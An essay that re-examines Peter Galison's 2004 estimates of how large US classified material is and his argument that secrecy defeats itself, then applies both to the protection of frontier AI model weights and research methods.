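# Peter Galison's "Removing Knowledge" and the secrecy of frontier AI

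## How Galison measured the classified world

*Removing Knowledge* (2004) is an essay on government secrecy in the journal *Critical Inquiry* by Peter Galison, a historian of science and physics at Harvard University. He argues that the United States keeps more writing secret than its great open libraries hold, and that trying to stop technical knowledge from spreading is self-defeating. He calls the study of how people hide knowledge "antiepistemology", and he draws most of his examples from nuclear weapons. The essay is now relevant to AI because the companies that build the most capable models guard the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and much of their research, and some people want the US government to classify that research. Few writers on AI cite Galison. One who does uses the essay's opening estimate of the size of the secret world, which is weaker than it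 looks.

### How information becomes secret

Most American secrets come from a system that presidents have set up by executive order for information about defense and foreign relations. Officials classify information as Confidential if they would expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they would expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they would expect exceptionally grave damage. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives these definitions. The office, part of the National Archives, monitors how agencies classify information, and most of the official numbers in this section come from its annual reports.

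Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret, and only a small group of officials may make it. In 2001, the 4,132 officials with this authority made 260,678 such decisions, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2001 Report to the President* (2002). Anyone with a clearance who repeats, paraphrases or reworks the secret in a new document must mark that document too, which is called derivative classification. The writer either copies the marking from a source or follows a classification guide, in which an original classifier lists what about a subject is secret. Agencies reported 32,760,209 derivative acts in 2001, about 125 for every original one. An analyst who draws on one secret cable in ten memos adds ten derivative acts to the total.

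Nuclear weapons information needs no such decision. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside the government. Its legal name is Restricted Data, but it is usually called "born secret", a rule that comes up again in the debate over classifying AI research. Galison writes that if he thought of a new way to channel X-rays from the fission stage of a hydrogen bomb to its fusion stage, and wrote it down, the law would forbid him to possess his own page. He describes an exception for isotope separation, the step that yields bomb-grade uranium. A separation technique stays in the open until it shows real promise of producing practical quantities. He also cites a 1995 National Research Council estimate that the Department of Energy held some 280 million pages of nuclear secrets, enough to occupy its reviewers for 9,000 years.

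### The count

Galison first estimates the size of the open world from the Library of Congress, which has about 500 miles of shelves. At 15 million pages a mile, it holds 7.5 billion pages. Nobody can measure the classified shelves this way, so he estimates how many pages are classified each year. Agencies reported about 33 million classification acts in 2001, both original and derivative. He multiplies this by ten pages per act, a mean from a 1996 Department of Energy analysis, and gets 330 million new classified pages a year. By comparison, Harvard's more than one hundred libraries added about 220,000 volumes in a year, or some 60 million pages.

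To estimate the total from the annual rate, he supposes that 2001 was a typical year. Twenty-five such years, back to 1978, give roughly 8 billion pages. He grants that the rate had been rising, and calculates that steady growth from zero would halve the total to 4 billion. Finally, he compares the four million Americans who hold security clearances with the 500,000 college teachers. He concludes that the classified world is "five to ten times larger" than the open literature in libraries, "[w]hether one figures by acquisition rate, by holding size, or by contributors".

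| Measure | Classified | Open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages added in a year | 330 million | 60 million (Harvard) | 5.5 |
| Pages held, if 2001 was typical | 8 billion | 7.5 billion (Library of Congress) | 1.1 |
| Pages held, if growth was steady from zero | 4 billion | 7.5 billion (Library of Congress) | 0.5 |
| People | 4 million clearance holders | 500,000 college teachers | 8 |

So his own numbers support his claims about growth and people, but not the one about holdings. His figure for net growth, after declassification, is 250 million pages, which lowers the first ratio to about 4. Including older papers would not support the claim about holdings either. Agencies had already released 1.1 billion of the 1.6 billion historically valuable pages that were at least 25 years old. Adding the remaining half billion, or the Department of Energy's 280 million, would barely change the ratio.

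Galison's cross-check from cost doesn't work as written. He takes the $5.5 billion that the government and its contractors spent on the classification system in 2001, divides it by the Department of Energy's cost of about $0.30 per secure document per year, and arrives at 7.5 billion pages. But $5.5 billion divided by $0.30 is 18.3 billion documents, or 183 billion pages at ten pages each. Even if the $0.30 were a price per page, the answer would be 18.3 billion pages. The $5.5 billion is also the wrong sum to divide. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's breakdown, it includes $859 million for vetting people and $2.5 billion for computer security, and it leaves out the CIA, which classified its own costs. Agencies spent $221 million on "classification management", which covers controlling, archiving and destroying classified material. At $0.30 a document and ten pages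 a document, that comes to 7.4 billion pages, close to Galison's figure. Galison may have started from that amount, but the essay doesn't mention it, and one department's unit cost is weak evidence about the whole government.

The growth figure also has problems, although it looks more solid. It assumes ten pages per document. Galison notes that the Joint Security Commission estimated three in 1994, which would reduce the 330 million pages to 99 million, less than twice Harvard's intake. The bigger problem is the 33 million, which is far higher than any yearly total before 2000. The total went from 5.8 million in 1996 to 8.0 million in 1999, and then derivative acts jumped by 189 percent in one year and 44 percent in the next. The Information Security Oversight Office attributed the jump to e-mail rather than to new secret programs, and it suspected overcounting. It asked whether an agency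 would count a classified e-mail sent to 100 people as one act or one hundred.

The Information Security Oversight Office's investigation led to one component of the Defense Department, whose figures had been inconsistent since 2000. In its *Report to the President 2003* (2004), dated some months before Galison's essay appeared, the office removed that component's derivative decisions for three years, which cut the total for 2001 from 33.0 million to 8,650,735. At ten pages each, that is 87 million pages, about 1.4 times what Harvard added and fewer than the 100 million pages that agencies declassified in the same year. The new total is a minimum, because the office removed all of the component's derivative decisions and the component presumably classified something. The true ratio of classified growth to Harvard's could therefore lie anywhere between 1.4 and 5.5, and Galison used the top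 of that range.

The revision also weakens the estimate of holdings, because the figure first reported for 2001 was far from typical. In 1992, agencies made 5,868,689 derivative decisions and 480,843 original ones, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1992 Report to the President*. Seven million acts a year for 25 years, at ten pages each, would make 1.75 billion pages. Adding the unreleased older papers and the nuclear files would bring the total to about 2.5 billion, a third of the Library of Congress.

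### What a page count leaves out

This comparison treats classified pages and library pages as equivalent, although most classified pages exist because somebody restated a secret already on file. The Information Security Oversight Office itself regards totals of these derivative classifications as a reflection of how much paperwork an agency produces, not of new judgments about what to classify. But counting only original decisions would leave out some new information. A weapons engineer whose new test results fall under an existing classification guide marks them derivatively, even though nobody has written them down before. The derivative totals therefore mix new findings with repeated memos about old ones, and readers can't separate the two from the totals alone.

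Libraries also choose what to catalog. Harvard doesn't catalog the university's e-mail, whereas the classification totals include any secret message that an agency chooses to count. It would be fairer to compare the government's secret paperwork with its unclassified paperwork, which Galison doesn't estimate. The comparison of people has a similar flaw. Many people with clearances are soldiers, guards, clerks and technicians, who may see secrets but never write anything resembling research. College teachers are also only a fraction of those who add to open knowledge, as Galison acknowledges when he mentions inventors, industrial scientists and programmers.

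The size of a body of writing also doesn't show how much information it contains or whether it should be secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), a research group that has long tracked government secrecy, compared such totals to stock market averages, which are a poor guide to the health of an economy. It wrote that changes in the volume of classification "say nothing about its quality or legitimacy".

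Galison acknowledges that nobody has a good idea how many classified documents exist, and he thinks the highest estimate, a trillion pages, may be too high. A more modest claim still holds if ten pages a document is about right. In that case, agencies in 2001 classified more pages than one of the world's largest university library systems acquired, and the total classified stock was somewhere between a third of the size of the Library of Congress and roughly equal to it. These figures are enough to refute the idea Galison set out to attack, that classified papers are a small addition to the open record. They don't show that the classified world is larger than the open one, and they give no reason to think it contains more knowledge.

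### The figures since 2004

Derivative classification later exceeded even the inflated total for 2001. Agencies reported 15,294,087 derivative decisions in 2004, the year of the essay, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004*. They reported 80.12 million in 2013, according to a passage of the official report that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced. The number then fell to 52,778,354 in 2015, according to the National Coalition for History, and to just over 49 million in 2017, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. By Galison's method, the 2015 figure amounts to about 530 million pages, nearly nine times Harvard's intake when he wrote.

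The later totals, which would seem to vindicate him, are less reliable than their eight digits suggest. Agencies estimated them by sampling, and in its *Report to the President* for 2016 the Information Security Oversight Office called the data "problematic" to capture and to analyze. The total fell in 2013 partly because agencies corrected their estimates. Under the instructions on the counting form that the GSA (General Services Administration) hosts, agencies include e-mail and leave out copies, and an average of ten pages is hard to believe for a total that includes so much e-mail.

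Original decisions meanwhile fell 97 percent, from 2,030,770 in 1987 (according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1987 Report to the President*) to 58,501 in 2017. Once an agency has a guide for a subject, its staff can classify new material derivatively, so decisions that might have counted as original are counted as derivative instead. The drop therefore doesn't show that the government had almost stopped creating secrets.

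The count for 2017 appears to be the last. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *2018 Report to the President*, its director, Mark Bradley, dropped the statistical summaries because he wanted uniform, accurate figures that reflected how agencies work with digital files. He wrote that agencies were by then creating petabytes of classified and controlled data each month (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). In the *2019 Report to the President*, he announced an end to all "outdated and ineffective" data collection. The office's data for 2024 include the number of original classifiers, which had fallen to 1,661, but no total for derivative decisions. Costs would be a poor substitute because agencies' reported spending on clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024, and the office could not tell whether the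 spending had changed or only the accounting.

Galison's ratio was still being cited after the statistics behind it were out of date. In *Asking the Oracle* (2016), an essay on surveillance and big data, Kate Crawford, who later wrote *Atlas of AI* (2021), describes searching the archive of intelligence documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. She places the archive within a "classified empire" that was "once estimated to be growing five times faster" than public knowledge. She cites page 229 of Galison's essay, but the fivefold growth is on page 230 and the "classified empire" is on page 231.

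Crawford picked growth from Galison's three measures. His arithmetic supports it, and her "once estimated" is a fair hedge, but she left out his assumptions. Readers can't tell from her sentence that the figure compares a single year of federal paperwork with one university's book purchases, or that the official count it relies on had shrunk by almost three-quarters twelve years earlier. Her account of the archive also gives some idea of what classified pages are like. She found technical manuals, internal newsletters, memos and many PowerPoint slides with clip art of wizards and four-leaf clovers.

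## Why Galison thought secrecy defeats itself

Galison's main argument concerns what happens when officials try to stop technical knowledge from spreading, and it would hold even if the classified world were quite small. Epistemology is the study of how people come to know things, and Galison uses "antiepistemology" for the study of how knowledge "can be covered and obscured", as well as for the practice itself. Its clearest case is classification, which he calls "the art of nontransmission". Classifiers need some idea, even an unspoken one, of what knowledge is and how it spreads, and Galison thinks theirs is wrong.

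### Two kinds of secret

American classifiers have long distinguished subjective secrets, such as the hour of a division's planned parachute drop, from objective ones, such as the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits.

| Subjective secret | Objective secret |
|---|---|
| Compact: a few words can state it | Diffuse: it may take volumes to state in usable form |
| Transparent: anyone can understand it | Technical: only people with training can understand it |
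| Arbitrary: somebody's choice made it so | Determinable: anyone with enough effort and equipment can find it |
| Changeable: a commander can revise the plan | Eternal, or nearly so: a law of nature or a finely worked-out process |
| Perishable: it loses its value after the event | Long-lasting: it stays worth hiding |

Objective secrets are harder to keep because others can discover them while they are still dangerous. A fact about uranium stays dangerous for as long as people can build bombs, so the government wants to hide it indefinitely, but any country with a good laboratory can measure it. By contrast, nobody can deduce the hour of a parachute drop from physics, and it hardly matters a day later.

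In *Secrecy in Three Acts*, Galison (2010) dates the change to the Second World War and its aftermath. The Espionage Act of 1917 protected secrets such as troop positions and fort layouts, which lost their value when the fighting ended. Even radar secrets were short-lived, because a set advanced in 1943 was obsolete in 1944. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set no end date for secrecy, since even a crude atomic bomb remains a threat.

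Officials who classify information must answer a series of questions, which Galison takes from a 1999 Pentagon handbook. They ask whether the government owns or controls the information, or whether someone produced it for the government. They check whether it belongs to a field that the rules cover, such as weapons or cryptology. They also judge whether disclosure would damage national security, and the severity of the damage sets the level, from Confidential to Top Secret. They must find out what other people already know, including what foreign countries have discovered but not published. They then identify the "net national advantage" of secrecy, which might be surprise, a lead in manufacturing, or hiding the government's interest in a subject. To choose what to protect, they look for "the things that really make this effort work". Finally, they estimate how long the secret will last.

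Galison is fascinated that the officials who answer these questions well understand a technology about as thoroughly as someone who plans to copy it. They analyze how a device works and how its parts connect, as any good student of technology would, but they do it to keep anyone else from learning the same thing.

### Whole fields or single facts

Once officials know what matters, they can close a whole field or try to remove only the critical facts. Galison argues that neither works.

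After the war the government closed much of nuclear physics. By 1948 it had released the properties of the elements up to actinium, number 89 in the periodic table, but thorium, uranium and plutonium were still off limits. Closing a field on this scale produces more guarded paper than anyone can manage. It keeps useful results from industry and from other defense laboratories, and people who see the stamp on everything stop taking it seriously. In 1970 a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that the United States would do better to disclose far more, even if the Soviet Union disclosed nothing in return. Secrecy had not kept Britain and China from building hydrogen bombs, and the country led the world in fields that it had opened, such as transistors, computers and microwave electronics. (American industry was also very strong in those fields, so openness may not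 deserve all the credit.)

Others had made the point much earlier. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) that nine young physicists wrote a manuscript just after Hiroshima to show that scientific secrecy was futile. In a September 1945 letter, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Wellerstein quotes the letter in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). But Bush also thought the details of the bomb's construction and manufacture were a real secret, and he did not propose to give them away.

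Galison thought protecting only such details would not work, because technical facts are connected and people can work out one from another. He compares it to trying to make a picture unreadable by removing the vital pixels one at a time. Until 1955 the government classified even the price of highly enriched uranium, which was about $25,000 a kilogram when ordinary uranium metal cost about $40. Presumably people could have inferred something from the price about how the Atomic Energy Commission made the enriched uranium.

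His longest example is electromagnetic separation, which uses a magnetic field to bend the paths of uranium ions so that the lighter, explosive kind lands apart from the heavier kind. In 1946 the government released the physics of electrical discharges in a vacuum, and the control circuits, as long as nobody mentioned the secret plants. In 1947 it released the physics of the separation process itself, without production details. By 1952 it let engineers publish the design and performance of a single separation unit, and almost the only thing they still had to hide was that the unit was part of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Galison calls this a "gradual erosion", but the government chose to release the information, and by 1952 it was enriching its uranium by another method, gaseous diffusion. The releases may be better evidence that the secret was losing its value than that the government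 couldn't keep it.

The rule for new separation methods is better evidence. The government leaves them open at first because the Department of Energy needs companies and universities to invent them. Galison points out that by the time a laser method works well enough to become secret, the journal articles, skilled operators, businesses and graduate students are already out in the world. The government can't have both outside help and control, but it tries to get both by waiting until a method works before making it secret.

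Galison then overstates his case when he writes that West Germany exported enrichment technology in the mid-1970s to South Africa, which "immediately began assembling and eventually detonating a nuclear bomb". South Africa did build six bombs, which it dismantled before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the program in 1993, but nobody has established that it ever exploded one, and de Klerk denied that it had. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. The cause is still disputed, and people who believe it was a bomb mostly suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help.

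Galison also puts the dilemma in philosophical terms. In the early twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein hoped to analyze language into atomic propositions, each stating one simple fact. Galison's examples are "Red patch here now" and a smell of ozone at noon. In Wittgenstein's version, each proposition is true or false independently of the others, so a person could strike one from the list and leave the rest untouched. The project failed. By 1929 Wittgenstein himself saw that even statements this simple are not independent, because if a spot is red, it isn't green. Philosophers also came to accept that they could not define facts without theory, and a theory ties many facts together. Galison thinks that people who classify information by listing forbidden facts one by one make the same mistake.

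This comparison proves less than Galison wants. Even if a rival could deduce a classified fact from other facts, classifying it still works if the deduction would take several years and a great deal of money. The Pentagon's last question is about how long the deduction would take, and we can't infer that from its being possible in principle.

### A justification borrowed from Coca-Cola

Some classifiers have also worried that their work has no sound basis. In a long study for the Department of Energy, with volumes in 1989 and 1993, Oak Ridge classification officer Arvin Quist repeatedly remarked that there were no principles for deciding what to classify. Need-to-know rules had made this worse, because classifiers in different fields could not exchange ideas. Quist found the foundation he wanted in trade secret law, which judges had developed in open court for more than a century.

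Trade secrets and military secrets are closely parallel. A company's formula and a weapon design must both actually be secret, and their owners must work to protect them. In *United States v. Heine*, a court cleared a man who had sent aviation information abroad, because the government had not guarded that information at home. Both kinds of secret must have military or commercial value, must have taken real effort to develop, and must be hard to reconstruct from reference books or by taking a product apart. Employees who leave may use their general skills elsewhere but not the specific secret. Quist's model of a well-kept secret was the recipe for Coca-Cola, which supposedly only two executives know.

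Galison finds the borrowing from business law as revealing as the parallel itself. He thinks hardly anyone inside the system would have felt the need for such a justification at the height of the Cold War, but by its end a senior official was using business law to justify state secrecy.

The parallel also fails where Quist most needs it. Trade secret law gives a company no claim against a rival who discovers the formula independently. Nuclear information is born secret, so the law covers even people who discover it independently, and Galison notes that they could go to prison for publishing their own results. Coca-Cola's recipe is also an arbitrary mixture that somebody chose, so its long survival as a secret is no reason to expect that a fact of physics will stay secret as long.

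### What Galison thinks secrecy costs

Galison's strongest practical complaint is that secrecy protects bad ideas from criticism. The Navy put $2.7 billion into the A-12 attack aircraft, a highly restricted program that never produced a workable plane, and another $3.9 billion went into the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile. He says that the nuclear-powered airplane and the X-ray laser, a missile defense weapon meant to be powered by a nuclear explosion, rested on assumptions that open scientific review would have refuted. This is plausible, and his examples show that secrecy can keep a bad project going. But they don't show how often it does, and Galison doesn't compare secret programs with open ones, which also fail expensively.

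He also blames compartmentalization, the practice of telling each official only what their job requires, for the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. In *Agnotology in Action*, a later dialogue with his fellow historian Proctor, Galison connects Iraq to his fear for democracy. Going to war is the most important decision a society makes, he says, and neither the public, Congress nor the courts could assess the claim that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, because the government's case appealed to secret knowledge. There was no real evidence. The harm came from citizens being unable to check the government's case, and it would have occurred even if no classified fact had leaked.

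### Did silence mislead the Germans?

Early in the essay, Galison gives an example of secrecy that worked. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on nuclear fission. He writes that "the effect was immediate" and that German scientists spent the war trying to build a reactor with heavy water rather than "the vastly more useful graphite". Both are moderators, which slow neutrons so that they split more uranium. Yet in *Peter Galison Interviewed by B. R. Cohen* (Cohen, 2013), he used the same episode to show that secrecy can itself reveal information, since "the very absence of fission articles told the Germans a lot".

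Both claims could be true, since a sudden silence can reveal that a rival takes a subject seriously and still hide what the rival has measured. But the dates fit neither claim well. The physicist Leo Szilard started asking colleagues for silence in early 1939. As Wellerstein told Grace, Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish scientists but not Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who published his finding that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons (the accepted figure is now 2.5) and said that a chain reaction seemed possible. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), it took more than a year from the spring of 1939 for the censorship to become fairly complete. By then the German army had been running its own uranium research for months, so the silence could not have alerted the Germans to the subject. The physicist well known for drawing the right conclusion from missing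 articles was a Soviet, Georgy Flerov, who noticed the gap in 1942 and wrote to Stalin.

The best case for Galison's first claim rests on a single unpublished measurement. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. He got a low, encouraging value but didn't publish it after Szilard pressed for secrecy. In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Germany and got a value more than twice as high, close to the limit at which a reactor could work. He concluded that graphite was unsuitable. If Bothe had been able to read Fermi's result, he might have suspected that his graphite was impure.

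Bothe's graphite was impure, but a journal article could not have solved that problem. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The Siemens graphite that Bothe used had two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity, mainly boron, as the graphites Fermi's group tested. The Germans discovered the impurity themselves. Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in April 1941, and the army's February 1942 review acknowledged impurities but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and could take over a large manufacturer's production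 to refine it.

Szilard's own doubts damage the usual story even more. Although he knew Fermi's encouraging number, in February 1941 he still thought beryllium or heavy water looked more promising than graphite. Graphite was also not "vastly more useful" in physical terms. A German calculation, which Park and colleagues consider consistent with the later American reactors, gave heavy water ten times the neutron multiplication of carbon for the same amount of uranium. Graphite's advantage was that a country with the right coke could get hundreds of tons of it. Popp and de Klerk (2023) found in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that the German project did no work on a bomb or on plutonium, so a graphite reactor would not by itself have given Germany a bomb.

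The silence may have confused the Germans for a few months, but it probably didn't determine which reactor they built. Galison overlooked a detail that better supports his argument. The German army circulated reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's work on boron. Park and colleagues don't say that the rule was the reason, but Galison attributes this kind of damage to compartmentalization.

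In Wellerstein's view, the lasting effect of Szilard's campaign was that physicists got used to having their papers reviewed for security. That arrangement grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set up that secrecy expected most of it to end soon after the war.

### Failure, or time at a price

The dilemma shows secrecy to be a failure only if the purpose of secrecy is to hide knowledge forever. The Pentagon's handbook lists lead time among the advantages of classification and assumes that secrets expire, so showing that they do expire doesn't refute its case for classification. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the hydrogen bomb's key principle in 1951, and the U.S. government released a one-sentence description of it in 1979, the year the government tried and failed to stop a magazine article on the subject. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, China and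 France had all built hydrogen bombs. Secrecy didn't stop countries with large weapons laboratories. It may have slowed them, although the dates alone don't show by how much.

A leaked fact doesn't give a rival a finished weapon, either. In Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, Eglė Rindzevičiūtė cites the historian Michael Gordin's finding that Soviet engineers working on their first bomb had to establish the properties of their own epoxies, washers and solder, even where they had full American details. That helps the case for delay, because a rival who learns the fact still has years of work to do. It also suggests that people often credit secrecy with delays that materials and manufacturing would have caused anyway.

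Galison wants to keep secrecy from overwhelming everything else, not to abolish it. In Galison and Proctor, he says that going from alarm at its growth to publishing the recipe for binary nerve gas would be a non sequitur "that could get us killed". This position is more moderate than the 2004 essay suggests, and it means that somebody still has to decide which facts to hide. In his reply to the reviewers in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, Wellerstein writes that the better he understood the censors, the harder it became to see simple answers to their problems. He adds that activists against secrecy often accepted that some was necessary but trusted only themselves to decide what to keep secret.

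The better version of Galison's argument is that secrecy gives officials an advantage for a limited time but remains a burden after the advantage is gone. Wellerstein's one firm lesson from the nuclear case is that systems of secrecy "are easier to create than to un-create". Galison compares them to a ratchet, and puts the cost of government secrecy at about $15 billion in 2014, more than the budget of the Department of Labor. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, takes from Wellerstein's book that nuclear secrecy has been "messy, inconsistent, and often self-defeating", and that revealing its abuses after the Cold War changed the nuclear system very little. On this reading, the argument is strongest against old, broad secrecy about things that others can discover, and much weaker against a narrow secret that nobody can deduce, such as an AI model's weights.

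### Automated censors

AI appears in the essay only as a tool for sorting secrets. The government had more digital documents than people could review, and Galison reports that it was starting a "massive effort" to have AI classify and declassify them. He doubted this would help, because software that marks sensitive passages still removes information piece by piece. He considered how much a democracy should hide from its citizens to be a political problem that no "automated Original Classifier or declassifier" could settle.

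Matthew Connelly, a professor at Columbia University, later tried to build a declassifier of this kind. His History Lab gathered a very large collection of declassified documents and used them to train software to predict which records should stay secret and which the government could safely release. His book about official secrecy, *The Declassification Engine*, is named after the project. *Can AI Really Help Solve the Problem of Overclassification?*, a critical review published in The Bulwark in February 2023, reported that government agencies were skeptical of the idea. The reviewer would not trust the chatbots of the day with life-and-death secrets either. That objection is much weaker now because AI models have improved enormously, but Galison's objection did not depend on the software's accuracy.

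Part of the problem is labor. The Department of Energy has a 9,000-year backlog, so software that found the harmless pages would help a great deal, and Galison's argument gives no reason not to use it. But software trained on past decisions would learn to copy officials' judgments about what to keep secret, which may have been wrong. A model that can tell which passages would give a secret away could also help an outsider reconstruct that secret from the passages the government released.

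People also disagree about how to weigh the dangers of secrecy against those of leaks, even when they have the same records. Connelly thinks that excessive secrecy contributed to the disaster at Pearl Harbor because it kept intelligence from those who needed it. The Bulwark's reviewer agrees but replies that leaks contributed too, because Japan improved its codes after the codebreaker Herbert Yardley revealed American successes in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Americans then read them more slowly.

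## The case for keeping AI weights and methods secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within a few years, and he thought it would decide the military balance between the United States and China. He wrote that American companies were protecting the technology no better than a typical startup protects its software, and would soon lose it to the Chinese government through neglect.

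### What there is to steal

Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind the models. The weights are a single file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of the whole investment. He didn't think the theft of weights mattered much in 2024, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was of little use to China without the methods used to make it. He thought it would matter a great deal once a model could do AI research, because a government that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, even if its own laboratories had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish.

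He thought the algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner, because the companies were already inventing the methods they would use to build AGI. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year. If American companies kept their methods to themselves for long enough, the advantage could equal having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. American export controls on chips, by comparison, raised Chinese companies' costs perhaps threefold.

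Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for the sake of safety. With a lead of one or two years, he argued, the United States would have time to make very powerful systems safe, but with one or two months it would be in a race with no room for caution. Galison's observation that technical secrets come out eventually doesn't refute this, because Aschenbrenner needs them to last only a few years. (His historical model is Szilard's campaign for secrecy about fission, which he says succeeded "just in time", although the graphite episode is poor evidence for that.)

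Aschenbrenner thought AI companies could keep their breakthroughs secret, since probably only dozens of people at each company needed the details of any one. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. Trading strategies are a better comparison than Coca-Cola's recipe because rivals could discover them independently. But trading firms don't usually have to protect their secrets from a foreign intelligence service, and Aschenbrenner conceded that AI companies could not do so without the government's help.

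His answer on how much secrecy would slow research is less convincing. He wrote that the country would be better off with an advantage that grew at 90 percent of the normal speed than losing all of it to theft. He assumes that strict security would work and would slow research by only about a tenth, and that without it everything would leak at once. If half the secrets would have stayed safe anyway, or if rivals would soon have found them independently, the slowdown would protect much less.

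### What protection would involve

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published a study of how to protect model weights. The study, which Aschenbrenner called the best public resource on the subject, defined five levels of security, from one that stops amateur hackers to one that might stop the most capable governments. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the top level would require isolated data centers, heavily vetted staff and some defenses that nobody has invented yet. Vetting could exclude many of the people such a project would want, since by one count almost half of the top researchers come from China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups, because most people in an AI laboratory never need to read the weights of its best model.

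That reply doesn't work for methods, because researchers have to know them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND extended its five levels to "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some are simple enough for an outsider to learn from an overheard phone call. The 20 experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that insiders and human spies were a greater danger than hackers. In 2023, however, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models.

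The main defense that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalization, which Galison blames for intelligence failures. At the lower security levels, it means little more than sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest, nobody would work in more than one of the most secret compartments, and researchers might have to live on site. RAND acknowledges that this would be especially hard in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several areas. The experts generally agreed that strong security was necessary and would be a heavy burden, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted the need for advanced physical protections such as soundproofing. The main disagreement was over whether the most disruptive measures were worth the burden. RAND takes no position on which insights a company should hide.

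People can also want this security without wanting the United States to win a race. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and they treat security for weights and for algorithmic secrets as separate research questions within that plan. A stolen model could presumably let someone outside the agreement continue development. The best level of secrecy depends on whom it is meant to keep out. Barnett and Scher also consider a world in which governments restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, where security would have to keep out terrorists and criminals but let rival governments see how far each project had got.

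### Where weights and insights fit in Galison's scheme

None of these writers uses Galison's distinction between subjective and objective secrets, and Galison has not applied it to model weights. Neither weights nor methods fit the distinction neatly.

| Galison's test | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Can a few words state it? | No, the file can run to terabytes | Often, though some fill tens of thousands of lines of code |
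| Can anyone understand it? | Almost nobody can read the numbers, but many people could run the model | Only people with training |
| Can a rival find it independently? | Not the same numbers, but possibly an equally capable model | Yes |
| Can the owner change it? | Yes, by training again | Not the fact that a method works |
| Does it lose its value? | Yes, as better models appear | Usually, after anything from weeks to years |

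The weights are closest to a subjective secret, because they are arbitrary. They depend on many choices and accidents in training, so a rival that starts from scratch will not end up with the same file. Galison's argument that people can work out one technical fact from others therefore has little force against guarding the file. But a rival only needs a model that can do the same things, and any company with enough chips, data and skill can try to train one.

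Insights are objective secrets because they concern what works, which anyone with the means can discover. Objective secrets usually take volumes to state, and this is the one feature that makes them easier to protect, but these insights can be stated briefly. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is one of the simple ideas that RAND has in mind. Galison's argument applies fully to such a secret, since it can be passed on as easily as the hour of an attack and others can discover it independently, as they can the properties of uranium.

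Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but only one, and it will go out of date. A stolen method doesn't supply a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains later, provided the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its inventors published it could have made every model they trained afterwards more useful.

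Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully prevent others from copying what it can do. Once a company sells access to a model, customers can collect its answers and train another model to produce similar ones, which is called distillation. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to build its R1 model from OpenAI's o1. Distillation copies a model's behavior but produces different weights, although AI Frontiers describes it as partly reconstructing the original ones.

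### How long AI secrets last

The best available evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the score of each major open-weight model on a combined index of tests with the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi came out a month before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

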